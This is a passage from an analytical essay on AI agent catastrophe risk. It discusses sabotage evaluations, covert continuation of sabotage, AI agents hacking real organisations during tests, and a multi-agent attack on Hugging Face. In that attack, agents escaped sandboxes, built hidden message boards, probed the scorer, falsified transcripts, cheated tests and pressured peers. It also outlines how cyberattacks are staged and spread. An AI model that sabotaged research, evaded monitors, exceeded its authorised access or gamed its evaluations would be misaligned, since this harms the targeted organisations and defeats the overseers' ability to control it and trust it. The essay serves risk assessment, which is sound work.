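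In the second round, UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* tested Mythos Preview, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and a pre-release version of Opus 4.7. None started sabotaging research unprompted in any of the 297 scenarios, and the two newest models almost never refused. If each scenario is an independent trial, a model with this result could still have a true sabotage rate of up to about 1%, at 95% confidence. A company that gave such a model 1,000 safety tasks a day could see as many as ten attempts daily. The tests are good evidence against frequent sabotage, which diffuse sandbagging would require, but weaker evidence against one rare and damaging change.

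The models may also have behaved well because they suspected a test. In the first round, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility in 36.3% of cases when it could reason before answering, and Opus 4.5 in 17.1%. Souly and colleagues had made the simulated environment realistic enough that models could barely distinguish it from real use on ordinary tasks, but the sabotage scenarios stood out because the work was so sensitive. In the second round, every model could reliably identify the scenarios as tests when asked. A model that sabotages only when it judges detection unlikely could therefore pass, though these results don't show that any of the models were pretending.

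UK AISI also tested whether models would continue sabotage already under way. A separate model produced examples of sabotage, which the researchers cut off at various points and gave to each tested model as its own history. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none. When Mythos Preview continued after earlier reasoning about sabotage, it presented its work as harmless in 65% of cases, compared with 5% to 8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and the researchers don't know why the rates differ.

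At these rates, plans that depend on later runs look difficult. A plan that needed three more runs to continue it, each with an independent 7% chance of doing so, would succeed about once in 2,900 attempts. But in some of the other 93% of cases, the model could stop the sabotage without reporting it, and any fault that an earlier run had already merged would stay in place.

### Anthropic's changing estimates of the risk

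Anthropic has published several assessments of the risk that its models' own actions contribute to a later catastrophe. The overall risk estimate has gone up over time, but the list of ways this might happen has stayed much the same. It includes diffuse sandbagging, targeted sabotage of safety research, hidden code weaknesses that would help future misaligned models, poisoned training data, self-exfiltration, and rogue deployments.

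| Assessment | Main model | Anthropic's estimate of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 pilot | Claude Opus 4 | Very low, but not completely negligible |
| Early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low, but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026 | Several, including an unreleased "Model 2" | Low |

These estimates cover all the pathways together, and Anthropic doesn't give a probability for any single pathway. In the pilot, Anthropic (2025) was moderately confident that Opus 4 had no consistent dangerous goals and couldn't carry out complex sabotage undetected. By April 2026, the company was using Mythos Preview widely as an autonomous agent. Anthropic said this model had the opportunity to take most of the harmful actions the company had listed, although the model couldn't manage access controls. Anthropic could therefore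 no longer rule out a pathway on the grounds that the model lacked the necessary access.

Anthropic raised its risk estimate to "low" in August, after that summer's cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The blogger thezvi explains in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the company did so because it had become less certain of its individual arguments, although they still supported an estimate of very low risk.

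In its review of the early 2026 assessment, METR (2026) agreed with the overall estimate but found the reasoning weak in several places. It was most concerned that Opus 4.6 might have recognised when Anthropic was testing it. It also pointed to minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed, and suspected there was more. These concerns matter for sabotage because Anthropic's case relies heavily on having looked for bad tendencies and found none.

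thezvi objects that the August assessment concentrates too much on deliberate harm and leaves out honest mistakes. He points out that OpenAI's agents corrupted part of its training process in the summer as a side effect of what they were doing. This is a fair objection. Bad training data has the same effect on the next model whether or not an agent meant to produce it, and an agent with no wish to sabotage anything will show no sign of one in a test.

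### Whether one change could be enough

Shlegeris argued that catastrophes take many actions, but he made an exception for an AI that sabotages the alignment of its successors. An AI could plausibly do this in one run by putting a fault in a training grader. But the fault would have to affect enough of the training to change the new model's general behavior, and it would have to make the model dangerous rather than just bad at programming. The new model would then have to pass its tests. The model in the reward-hacking study misbehaved often enough for researchers to measure it, so a developer that ran similar tests would probably catch a model like that one.

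Developers also have several chances to find the fault. Anthropic says it avoids relying too heavily on any one experiment and investigates more important findings in more ways. It expects that staff could reverse most of the harm from targeted sabotage if they caught it reasonably quickly. If Opus 4.6 came across something that made it misaligned partway through its work, Anthropic thought it very unlikely that the model would already have the means to cause a catastrophe within a single context window. A long run can last for several context windows, so this claim is slightly narrower than one about a whole run.

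These checks give more protection the more they differ from one another. A human review, an automated review and an investigation months later could all miss a fault for the same reason, especially if they rely on the same records. After the Hugging Face attack, Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, though only on a small scale. In early 2026, Anthropic had not tested its automatic monitors end to end, and the monitors for its coding agents sampled at least 10% of most users' prompts. Anthropic has since improved its monitoring, but thezvi notes that its agents had unintended internet access 141,006 times in one evaluation, and that the company noticed only after events at OpenAI led it to review old records.

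For now, the argument from several checks is stronger, mainly because developers test the finished model as well as the code. Those tests can find bad behavior even if nobody knows which line caused it. The argument will weaken if companies let the same model write the code, review it and design the tests. Ten checks might then all miss the same things, and the chance that the sabotage survives could be much closer to the 50% in the example than to 11%.

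### Time, access and what must follow

A harmful edit could take minutes, or hours if the agent first has to understand the software. These times are a judgement, since the tests measured how often models attempt sabotage, not how long it takes.

The agent would need permission to edit the relevant code, which it would often have as part of its assignment. It would also need a reviewer's approval, unless the company lets agents merge their own work. It wouldn't need administrator rights or access to the model weights. This is also a judgement, but it fits what Anthropic has published about how its agents work.

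If the agent didn't merge the change during the run, someone has to merge it afterwards, and the company has to use the software before anyone finds the fault. The 11% chance of the fault passing ten checks undetected is calculated from an assumed detection rate. There is a catastrophe only if a badly trained or poorly monitored model then causes serious harm. The likelihood of that harm is a matter of judgement and depends largely on what later runs do.

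## Attacking outside computer systems

An attack on another organisation's computers, such as wiping its servers, can do all of its damage before the run ends, unlike copying weights or breaking a monitor. In 2026, agents broke into several real organisations within single runs. The damage was tiny compared with the billion-dollar figure in California's Act, mostly because the agents reached few machines and weren't trying to destroy anything.

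### The stages of an attack

Suppose an agent attacks a shipping company. It first gets control of one machine, such as an employee's laptop or a web server. It then looks for wider access, usually passwords or permissions that let it control other accounts. With those it can spread to more machines, inside the company and perhaps at its customers. It might then steal customer records or wipe every machine it has reached.

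Attackers can skip a stage. For example, an agent that finds the customer records on the first machine doesn't need to spread to others. The kind of harm depends on what the agent has done by the time it stops. Wiping machines that have no backups is a finished harm, stealing passwords is a dependent harm, and releasing a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, is a self-continuing harm.

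### A simulated company network

UK AISI built a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones to test whether agents can link these stages together. The attack has 32 steps, from finding out what is on the network to taking it over completely, and would take people an estimated 20 hours. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. Each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens. Mythos Preview was still improving as it neared that limit, so it would probably do better with a higher one.

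UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the attack in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three of ten. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives two of ten for GPT-5.5, based on AISI's earlier report. The newer Mythos Preview also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no model had finished before, in three of ten attempts.

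Ten attempts are too few to measure the improvement precisely. If two equally capable versions finished nine of 20 attempts between them, their totals would differ by three or more in more than a third of cases. The newer version's success on Cooling Tower is better evidence that it was more capable.

A small gain in reliability can also make a big difference to a long attack. If each step has the same independent chance p of success, the chance of finishing all 32 is

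p³²

A model that finishes 30% of the time would need a success rate of about 96.3% per step, and one that finishes 60% of the time would need 98.4%. Cutting the failure rate per step from 3.7% to 1.6% would therefore double how often the model finishes. The real steps aren't equally hard, however. At a constant 96.3% per step, a model would complete about 18 steps on average, but Mythos Preview completed 22, which suggests that its failures came disproportionately in the later steps.

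The simulated network had no active defenders or defensive software, and the agents were not penalized for setting off alarms. Suppose that in a real company, each step had a 2% chance of leading defenders to shut the agent out. A model that would otherwise finish 60% of the time would then finish about 31% of the time, or about 12% if the chance were 5% per step. These detection rates are invented, but METR's finding that agents are weak at stealth suggests that defenders could make a large difference. The Institute concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended companies after someone had gained access to the network.

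### Getting in

The simulated attacks start after the agent has gained entry, so its ability to break in must be tested separately. The usual test is a capture-the-flag exercise, in which an agent must find and exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve hidden information. No model could complete the Institute's expert-level exercises before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. The newer version solved all six tasks estimated to take an expert eight hours or more, on every attempt, so these tasks can no longer measure the limit of its ability.

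Some sceptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) recounts their point that GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of benchmarks, which means that two companies had models this capable. Models that anyone can download are only a little behind. In UK AISI's tests on simulated networks, one of them, GLM-5.2, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was seven months older.

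Capture-the-flag exercises usually contain a planted weakness, but Irregular, a firm that measures models' hacking ability, also tests models on current off-the-shelf software and hardware where nobody has planted one. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a sharp increase in capability in OpenAI's newest model. OpenAI gave Astra its Critical rating for cybersecurity after the model broke through a browser's protections and found several vulnerabilities in a hardened operating system. These results are more relevant to well-defended targets than success on The Last Ones, but finding a weakness in a product is different from getting through a particular company's defences unnoticed.

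### Break-ins during tests

The best-documented real attacks in single runs happened by mistake. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes how Claude models broke into three organisations while attempting capture-the-flag exercises. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they were online because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, which ran the test environments.

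UK AISI had its own incident from 25 to 28 July. It had deliberately given agents internet access for a hacking exercise, which it ran 122 times in two versions with seven models. UK AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions across ten runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) notes that all 19 belonged to a few connected behaviours, so they weren't 19 separate attacks.

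The table gives the main cases. The length of the most serious UK AISI run comes from a timeline that Willison (2026) reproduces, and the details of the other UK AISI run come from Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script*. Anthropic hasn't published how long its runs lasted.

| Agent | Duration | Access | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, four runs at Anthropic | Not published | Open internet, by mistake | Took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data |
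| Mythos 5, one run at Anthropic | Not published, but its malicious package was online for about an hour | Open internet, by mistake | 15 real systems ran the package, and the agent got into a security company |
| An internal research model, one run at Anthropic | Not published | Open internet, by mistake | Scanned about 9,000 targets, broke into one company's application, then stopped |
| Mythos 5, the most serious run at UK AISI | 34.5 hours | Open internet, on purpose | Failed to get malicious code into an open-source project |
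| Mythos 5, another run at UK AISI | Not published | Open internet, on purpose | Its code ran in at least 53 isolated containers that GitHub uses for untrusted code |

Anthropic's agents got in with basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July hadn't noticed the attacks. An agent with modest hacking skills can therefore complete the entry stage if it can search widely for an easy target. It has much less choice if it needs to attack one particular bank or power company.

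The package had the widest reach. Mythos 5 uploaded it to a public registry where programmers download code, and other people's systems installed it automatically, including a malware scanner at a security company. The agent obtained the company's credentials and used them to get further into its infrastructure, although it hadn't known the company existed when it uploaded the package. In a single run, the agent got into outside systems, widened its access and spread a little. But the package couldn't copy itself, and the registry's security systems removed it automatically.

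Anthropic found these cases by reviewing 141,006 runs. Six led to a break-in, or about one in 23,500. This is a poor estimate of how often Claude would attack real systems, because the 141,006 are runs in which Claude could have got online. thezvi's account suggested that they were runs in which it did. In September, Anthropic reported a fourth incident, also in an exercise from the same partner. The company had scanned a much larger set of transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found nothing else as severe. If Claude is good at recognising such attacks, Anthropic's own records probably contain no others as severe.

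Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models mostly believed that everything they reached was part of the exercise. Anthropic saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own. Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in all four runs that it had reached a real company, and it continued anyway. The research model stopped when it reached the same conclusion. The misunderstanding matters for predicting how often such attacks will happen, but an agent can do the same damage whether or not it thinks the company is real.

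### A day and a half on one attack

The 34.5-hour run at UK AISI shows that a single agent can pursue an attack for more than a day. The agent couldn't find a way into the simulated network, and wrongly concluded that a real open-source project was part of the exercise. It tried to get malicious code into the project and posed as several people to persuade a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. Another member of the public tested some of the agent's code in an isolated environment, and the agent briefly gained control of that environment but recovered nothing.

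The attack might have failed even if the maintainer had accepted the code. According to Chaos Labs, earlier versions could have compromised the project's developers or users, but the final version wouldn't have worked outside the test. The Institute found no harm from any of the runs. It also acknowledged that in several cases the margin between success and failure was narrow and depended on people being careful rather than on a technical barrier.

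The ten runs weren't independent. One agent published an access key, and agents in other runs found it, took control of the same account and used it to exchange messages. GPT-5.6 Sol took its two actions in a run where it had recovered this key. The rate of nine runs in 43 is therefore not a reliable estimate of how often Mythos 5 would do this in independent runs.

Willison and Chaos Labs blame the Institute's test setup. Willison found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given that the agents had internet access and no cyber filters, and Chaos Labs points out that only the agents' instructions marked the limits of the exercise. OpenAI adds that the instructions never explained how the agents could and couldn't use the internet. The setup explains why the attacks happened, and an ordinary coding assistant is unlikely to behave this way often. But some agents in ordinary use work under similar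 conditions, so these criticisms are less reassuring about what agents are capable of.

UK AISI has since studied similar behaviour in simulations. In September 2026, it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people install, more often in these simulations than earlier OpenAI models did. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off, Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

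This seems to conflict with OpenAI's claim that Astra is better aligned than Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. Gooding, in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, finds the contrast unintentionally comical. But the rate of completed attacks, which matters most for the harm one run can do, depends on ability as well as willingness. For example, these figures would follow if both models had attempted an attack in 35% of runs, with Sol completing 18% of its attempts and Astra 83%. OpenAI's claim could then be true for ordinary work while Astra was still more dangerous in a hacking exercise.

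### A campaign that people directed

In an earlier case, which Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, a group used Claude to spy on companies and government agencies. Anthropic called the group GTG-1002 and believed the Chinese state sponsored it. The group targeted about 30 organisations and got into a few of them. People ran the operation, but Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, including finding weaknesses, collecting passwords and sorting through stolen data.

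People chose the targets and made perhaps four to six important decisions in each intrusion, such as whether to move from scouting to attacking. They also had to deal with Claude's mistakes, which sometimes included claiming to have obtained passwords that didn't work. Some security researchers complained that Anthropic had released too little technical evidence for anyone to check its account.

The spies kept the campaign going between runs. They could start a new session after one failed, pass on what an earlier session had found, and keep the campaign on the same targets for weeks. GTG-1002 is therefore good evidence that agents can do much of the work in a serious attack, but weak evidence that an agent could carry out a whole campaign in one run. The agents achieved much less in the July incidents, where no human chose the victims or approved the steps.

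### How fast software can do damage

In past disasters, software has caused enormous losses within minutes or hours of its release, with no attacker still at work. But attackers, or other people, had done a lot of work beforehand.

The Slammer worm appeared on 25 January 2003. In its first minute, the number of infected machines doubled about every 8.5 seconds, and within ten minutes it had infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines, at least 75,000 in all. At its initial rate, it would have gone from one machine to 75,000 in less than two and a half minutes, but it slowed down because it was clogging the networks it was spreading through. It contained no instructions to destroy anything, but the congestion disrupted cash machines and delayed flights.

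Slammer's author could build on other people's work. The weakness Slammer used had been public for six months, a researcher had already shown how to exploit it, and Microsoft had released a fix that many owners hadn't installed. An agent might also be able to exploit a known weakness that many owners haven't fixed. But software companies now install many updates automatically, so a widespread weakness may not stay open as long after it becomes known.

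NotPetya did far more damage, which the White House estimated at about $10 billion. Russian military intelligence released it on 27 June 2017 through an update to Ukrainian accounting software, and it spread to multinational companies with offices in Ukraine. At the drug company Merck, it reached about 10,000 machines in 90 seconds and 20,000 in five minutes, according to a New Jersey court's 2023 ruling on the company's insurance claim.

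The preparation for NotPetya took much longer than its spread. The attackers had been able to tamper with the accounting software's updates since at least April, about ten weeks before the attack, which gave them a route into thousands of companies. One tool they used to move between machines inside those companies was a hacking tool the US National Security Agency had developed, which had leaked that spring.

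On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike accidentally caused an outage by sending out a faulty update, which Microsoft estimated crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but this didn't repair the machines that had already crashed, and staff had to fix many of them by hand. Parametrix, which models losses for insurers, estimated that the outage lost the largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion.

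CrowdStrike's faulty update reached 8.5 million machines in the 78 minutes it was available, while Mythos 5's malicious package ran on 15 in about an hour. The main difference was that CrowdStrike's customers had already installed its software and given it deep access to their computers. An agent that already had such access wouldn't need a long run to do as much damage as CrowdStrike's update, but gaining that access took CrowdStrike years and the NotPetya attackers weeks or more.

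### What a billion-dollar attack would take

The number of machines an agent would have to disable to cause a billion dollars of losses is roughly

N = $1 billion ÷ average loss per machine

The loss per machine varies widely. The table uses the CrowdStrike outage and two companies that NotPetya hit, Merck and the shipping company Maersk. Merck claimed $1.4 billion from its insurers. Maersk lost up to about $300 million and had to reinstall about 49,000 computers and servers.

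| Case | Machines affected | Loss | Average per machine | Machines for $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | 8.5 million | At least $5.4 billion | About $640 | 1.6 million |
| Maersk | 49,000 | $300 million | About $6,100 | 163,000 |
| Merck | 40,000 | $1.4 billion | $35,000 | 29,000 |

The CrowdStrike average is too low because the loss estimate covers only some of the affected companies. To cause a billion dollars of losses, Mythos 5's package would have had to run on nearly 2,000 times as many systems at Merck's rate, and about 100,000 times as many at CrowdStrike's. But Merck's case suggests that an attack on one large company could cause losses that large.

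A court might not count all of these losses toward the legal bar. California's Act counts damage to property or loss of it, but much of the cost of an outage is business that a company couldn't do while its computers were down. An attack could also pass the Act's other bar, for deaths and serious injuries. Completing the Cooling Tower simulation is relevant here, but it is far from proof that an agent could cause a deadly accident at a real plant, which may have physical safety equipment that the network doesn't control.

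A single run could reach enough machines by taking over a large company's network. The Last Ones shows that agents can complete this kind of attack on a small scale when no one is defending the network. Agents completed much of such an attack at Hugging Face, but many of them took part. A company the size of Merck would have more machines, more security staff and probably some separation between its networks. Maersk restored most of its systems in about ten days, and a company with good backups might recover faster and lose less.

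An agent could instead tamper with software that many companies install. This needs fewer actions, because the software's normal updates would spread the tampered code. The UK AISI run failed because a maintainer looked at the code, but Astra's 29.2% result in simulation suggests that newer models might succeed more often. However, most open-source projects have too few important users for this to be catastrophic. The agent would have to pick one that runs on tens of thousands of valuable machines, and such projects are more likely to have several careful reviewers.

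A worm would not need a reviewer's approval. Palisade's chain of self-copying agents spread in a similar way, but only between easy targets. To do a billion dollars of damage, a worm would need a weakness that remained unfixed on a great many machines. Astra's ability to find new vulnerabilities makes such a worm more plausible than it was a year ago. This route also depends the most on the agent's own skill, because the agent can't rely on a company's update system to distribute the attack.

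In all three routes, the agent would also have to do something destructive with its access. The agents in the 2026 incidents were trying to pass a test, and wiping a company's computers wouldn't have helped them. This is the best reason to expect that most intrusions will stay small. But an agent could also cause damage by accident. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a worm that he apparently didn't intend to be harmful, but a design mistake made it overload thousands of machines. An agent that released self-copying code to search for a flag could make the same kind of mistake.

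The risk also depends on whether we consider one particular run or many runs together. If each run had, hypothetically, a one in ten million chance of causing a billion-dollar loss, the risk from any particular run would be negligible. Over ten million independent runs, though, the chance of at least one such loss would be about 63%. Anthropic's review flagged 9.2 million transcripts, so ten million runs is a plausible number for a large developer. No incident so far gives a good way to estimate the actual chance per run.

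An AI agent with internet access could plausibly cause over a billion dollars in damage in a single run, but nobody has demonstrated this. It is most plausible for an agent that already works inside a company whose software updates itself on millions of machines, because a single faulty or malicious update could cause that much damage. It is much less plausible for an agent that starts with only an internet connection, which would have to gain similar access before anyone stopped it. Gaining that access took the NotPetya attackers at least weeks.

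### Time, access and what must follow

The most serious run at UK AISI lasted 34.5 hours, but the attack failed. If an agent worked four times as fast as an expert, it could do the 20 hours of work in The Last Ones in about five hours, but that speed is an assumption. Large damage can follow within minutes or hours of a release, as measured in Slammer, NotPetya and the CrowdStrike outage, but nobody has measured how long an agent would need to prepare something similar.

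To carry out a small intrusion, an agent needs internet access and a poorly protected target, as the Anthropic incidents showed. To cause a catastrophe, it would probably also need control of a widely used update system, administrator rights across a very large company, or an unfixed weakness on a great many machines. This is a judgement based on past attacks by people.

Once an agent has destroyed data and its backups, the harm requires no further action, and a worm or malicious update can continue without the agent. Stolen passwords and data cause further harm only if someone uses them. Whether an agent with enough access would do something destructive, on purpose or by accident, is also a matter of judgement.

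## What the Hugging Face attack needed many runs for

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 went much further than the single-agent attacks of that summer, but about 700 agents took part in it. That makes it a good case for checking which steps need many agents and which one agent can do alone. OpenAI reconstructed the events from its own systems, and Wijk and colleagues traced the agents' messages back to the runs that produced them.

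### From a stray file to a message board

OpenAI didn't intend its sandboxed agents to contact each other, but they all used the same internal software store, and their shared login also let them write to it. On 8 May, an agent in training was working on a spreadsheet task that depended on files it couldn't reach. It tried and failed to reach the internet through the store, and accidentally left a file there. Four days later, another agent needed a missing file and left a note in the store asking for it. Other agents found notes like this the next day and began writing their own.

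By 26 May, tips from other agents had helped some agents reach the internet. A month later, one agent obtained administrator rights over the store, and another used those rights to create a lasting account. When OpenAI replaced the store on 6 July, every message agents had left there disappeared.

When its hacking tests resumed on 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, capture-the-flag exercises in which an agent has to reach hidden data, or the flag, through one particular weakness. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

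Agents were leaving each other messages again by the afternoon of 8 July. At about 23:00 that night (all times are UTC), an agent that had decided its task was impossible asked for ideas in a different part of the store, not knowing that a message board already existed. Its request started a second board, which became the main one. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted almost 1,200 messages there, and by the end of 13 July about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

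The agents soon worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. OpenAI's scorer would have accepted that flag, so each agent could have passed its test without attacking anyone. But the agents wrongly believed that the scorer also checked how they had got the flag, and their attempts to get around this nonexistent check led to the attack.

### The break-in

| Time (UTC) | What happened |
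|---|---|
| 10 July, 09:41 | An agent shares 14 working Hugging Face credentials that it found exposed online |
| 11 July, 04:38 | The same agent gets a Hugging Face server to return private data |
| 11 July, 05:04 | Credentials for Hugging Face's live systems appear on the board |
| 11 July, 16:07 | An agent runs its own commands on a Hugging Face machine |
| 11–12 July, around midnight | An agent gets administrator-level access to a cluster, though only to read what is there |
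| Early 12 July | Agents start their own software in other connected clusters |
| 12 July, about 01:30 | Many agents stop at once |
| 13 July, 00:50 | Agents download Hugging Face's private source code |
| 13 July, later | Hugging Face locks the agents out |

The agents spread from one machine to several clusters in under 13 hours. In all, they ran commands on 41 of the machines that process Hugging Face's datasets, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories.

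Most of the agents joined the attack late. Wijk and colleagues looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began. Only about 20% were involved when news of the first stolen data reached the board, but over 90% joined soon afterwards. At the peak, about 60% of the traffic on the board concerned Hugging Face.

### How far individual runs got

Many of the agents ran for several days. OpenAI withheld the exact budgets, but the times at which particular agents appear in the two accounts give minimum lengths for their runs:

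| Agent | First and last known activity | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|
| The agent that started the main board | 8 July, about 16:00, to 9 July, after 17:00 | 25 hours |
| The agent that took over its notes | 9 July, about 08:30, to 11 July | 40 hours |
| The agent that found the credentials and got the first private data | 10 July, 09:41, to 11 July, 04:38 | 19 hours |

The attack reached administrator-level access on a cluster about 38 hours after the credentials were shared. At least one run lasted longer than that, so a single run had enough time for the whole sequence. It is much harder to say whether one agent had the ability to complete it.

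Single agents took some large steps. According to OpenAI, two agents independently gained control of the machine that hosted their sandbox on 9 July, and one of them then got past OpenAI's network controls and reached the internet. Wijk and colleagues describe a similar takeover from that day, but they couldn't tell whether the agent had worked out the method itself or mostly combined other agents' findings.

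The agent that found the credentials also got the first private data out of Hugging Face, 19 hours later. The agent that started the board had helped by noticing a restricted dataset on Hugging Face and asking whether anyone had a login, but an agent working alone could easily have had the same idea.

The two accounts differ on how much of the rest one agent did. OpenAI attributes the main chain of the break-in to "an instance" of its research model, which would be a single agent. Wijk and colleagues name one agent for the first theft of data and another for the first commands on a Hugging Face machine. Wijk and colleagues' version is probably more reliable, because they matched messages to individual transcripts, while OpenAI doesn't identify the agents. Even so, an agent that carried out only the second half of the chain would have got further into a real company than any agent in the Anthropic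 and UK AISI tests.

A good starting point didn't guarantee success. One agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol got onto a different machine by repeating the method that had worked on the first. It could read some information about that machine, but Hugging Face's systems rejected its requests for anything beyond that. Another agent used a credential from the board to read ten protected rows of a dataset.

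### What the investigators think took many runs

Wijk and colleagues list several things they think even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably couldn't have done alone. The table shows these alongside the main steps of the attack.

| Milestone | Who reached it |
|---|---|
| Control of the machine hosting the sandbox | Single agents, at least twice |
| Internet access from there | A single agent |
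| First private data from Hugging Face | A single agent, after another suggested looking for credentials |
| First commands on a Hugging Face machine | A single agent, using a method that an agent had already tested |
| Administrative access across several clusters | Several agents, some using credentials that others had obtained |
| Solvable versions of many of the impossible test programs | Many agents, probably out of reach for one |
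| Part of the command that started the scorer | Many agents, probably out of reach for one |
| Tools for falsifying their own transcripts | Many agents, probably out of reach for one |
| Shared internet access, a system for tracking crashes, and administrator rights over the rebuilt store | Many agents, probably out of reach for one |

The investigators say that one agent could not have done some of what the agents did to cheat on their test, but they don't say this about the break-in at Hugging Face. Many agents took part in the break-in, but neither account establishes that it needed many.

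The claim is also a judgement, because nobody gave a lone agent the same job to see how far it would get. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they can't easily tell how hard some of the milestones were, or how much the coordination helped rather than distracted the agents. It is unclear whether gaining administrator rights needed many runs. An agent had already obtained such rights in June through a weakness that OpenAI later closed, although agents were sharing information then too.

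Learning about the scorer is a much clearer case of something that needed many runs. An agent's run ends when it submits its answer, and the scorer starts only after that, so no agent, however capable, can learn from how its own answer is scored. With the board, an agent could leave behind a small program to report to the others after its own run ended. Several early attempts raised false alarms, and others produced nothing. One agent, with technical help from about half a dozen others, eventually revealed the beginning of the command that ran the scorer.

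### Agents that gave up their own chances

The group could also learn from mistakes that ended a run, which an agent working alone could not have done. On 9 July, an agent agreed to try something that might crash it beyond recovery, and it never reported back. Within about ten minutes, others were warning everyone not to repeat the experiment.

Some agents took on the job of recruiting volunteers for such experiments. They looked mainly for agents with little of their budget left, and sometimes put considerable pressure on them. One agent had promised to disable its own target program, which would almost certainly make it fail its task, but then tried to put this off for two hours. Another agent told it to keep its promise because the result could save hundreds of others. The first agent apparently decided to go ahead, though the investigators didn't confirm that it did.

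These sacrifices were often smaller than they sound. Many of the volunteers had already seen a flag they hadn't earned and believed the scorer would fail them for it. One volunteer with a very large budget left hesitated, then reasoned that its chances might be close to zero anyway. The agent that first thought of leaving a reporting program behind removed its own program a few minutes before submitting, because it judged the risk to its task too high.

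A general inclination to help and a supply of agents that thought they had little to lose were enough to produce a steady stream of risky experiments, even if no agent cared only about the group.

### Notes, credentials and a successor

About ten hours after the main board started, another agent found it and asked for the founder's notes. This agent had the same assignment as the founder but a much larger budget. The founder put its findings in a file and posted the file in pieces. From these the new agent learned, for example, that some code it had meant to inspect needed no further checking. It then organised the work on a much larger scale. Over the next days it sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active, and the agents that received them often passed parts on to others. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had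 received work from it, directly or indirectly.

The founder was still running at least eight hours after it handed over its notes, when it tested a technique that other agents had developed in the meantime. So the agents were cooperating in parallel as well as succeeding each other, and a successor could ask questions and get answers. If the billing firm ran one agent at a time, each morning's agent could read the previous day's notes but couldn't ask the agent that wrote them what they meant.

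The attack didn't depend on any one agent continuing to run. GPT-5.6 Sol, which did much of the analysis for the investigators, judged eleven agents to be the attack's most important coordinators, and all eleven had stopped by early on 12 July. Many other agents stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, but suspect that some outside process killed them. Activity fell sharply after that, partly because the agents had found little about the scorer at Hugging Face. The remaining agents still collected more credentials that afternoon and downloaded source code that night. They could do this because the passwords, tools and instructions were stored where other agents could reach them.

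Shared files even helped individual agents remember their own work. The agents' machines occasionally reset, which returned an agent's memory to an earlier point but left its messages on the board. One agent found messages that it had evidently written but didn't remember sending. Some agents began saving copies of their notes on the board so they could recover them after a reset.

The continuity was therefore mostly in files and credentials. This is encouraging in one respect, because a company can delete files and revoke credentials without understanding what any agent wants. When OpenAI did this on 5 and 6 July, the agents lost their messages and the access they had gained, and had to start again.

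But they started again within about two days. OpenAI thinks training had made this more likely. It had trained its models to work together through an official collaboration tool, and in rare cases they had learned to improvise other channels when the tool was switched off. Training then rewarded this, and the rate of the more serious unauthorised communication rose sharply during one of the training runs behind the research model. The habit was in the model's weights, so erasing the board couldn't remove it. The new agents didn't remember the old project, but they were inclined to begin a similar one. That inclination was weaker than a shared plan, but it was enough for them to rebuild the channel through which plans could spread.

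### What sharing does to the odds

Suppose that a break-in requires four separate discoveries, and that each agent has an independent 10% chance of making each one. A lone agent makes all four with probability 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000. If many agents work separately, at least one of them has to make all four. If they share everything, the group needs only one agent to make each discovery, and different agents can make different ones. With n agents that share, the chance is

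(1 − 0.9ⁿ)⁴

| Number of agents | At least one succeeds, working separately | The group succeeds, sharing every discovery |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 30 | 0.3% | 84% |
| 300 | 3% | Almost 100% |

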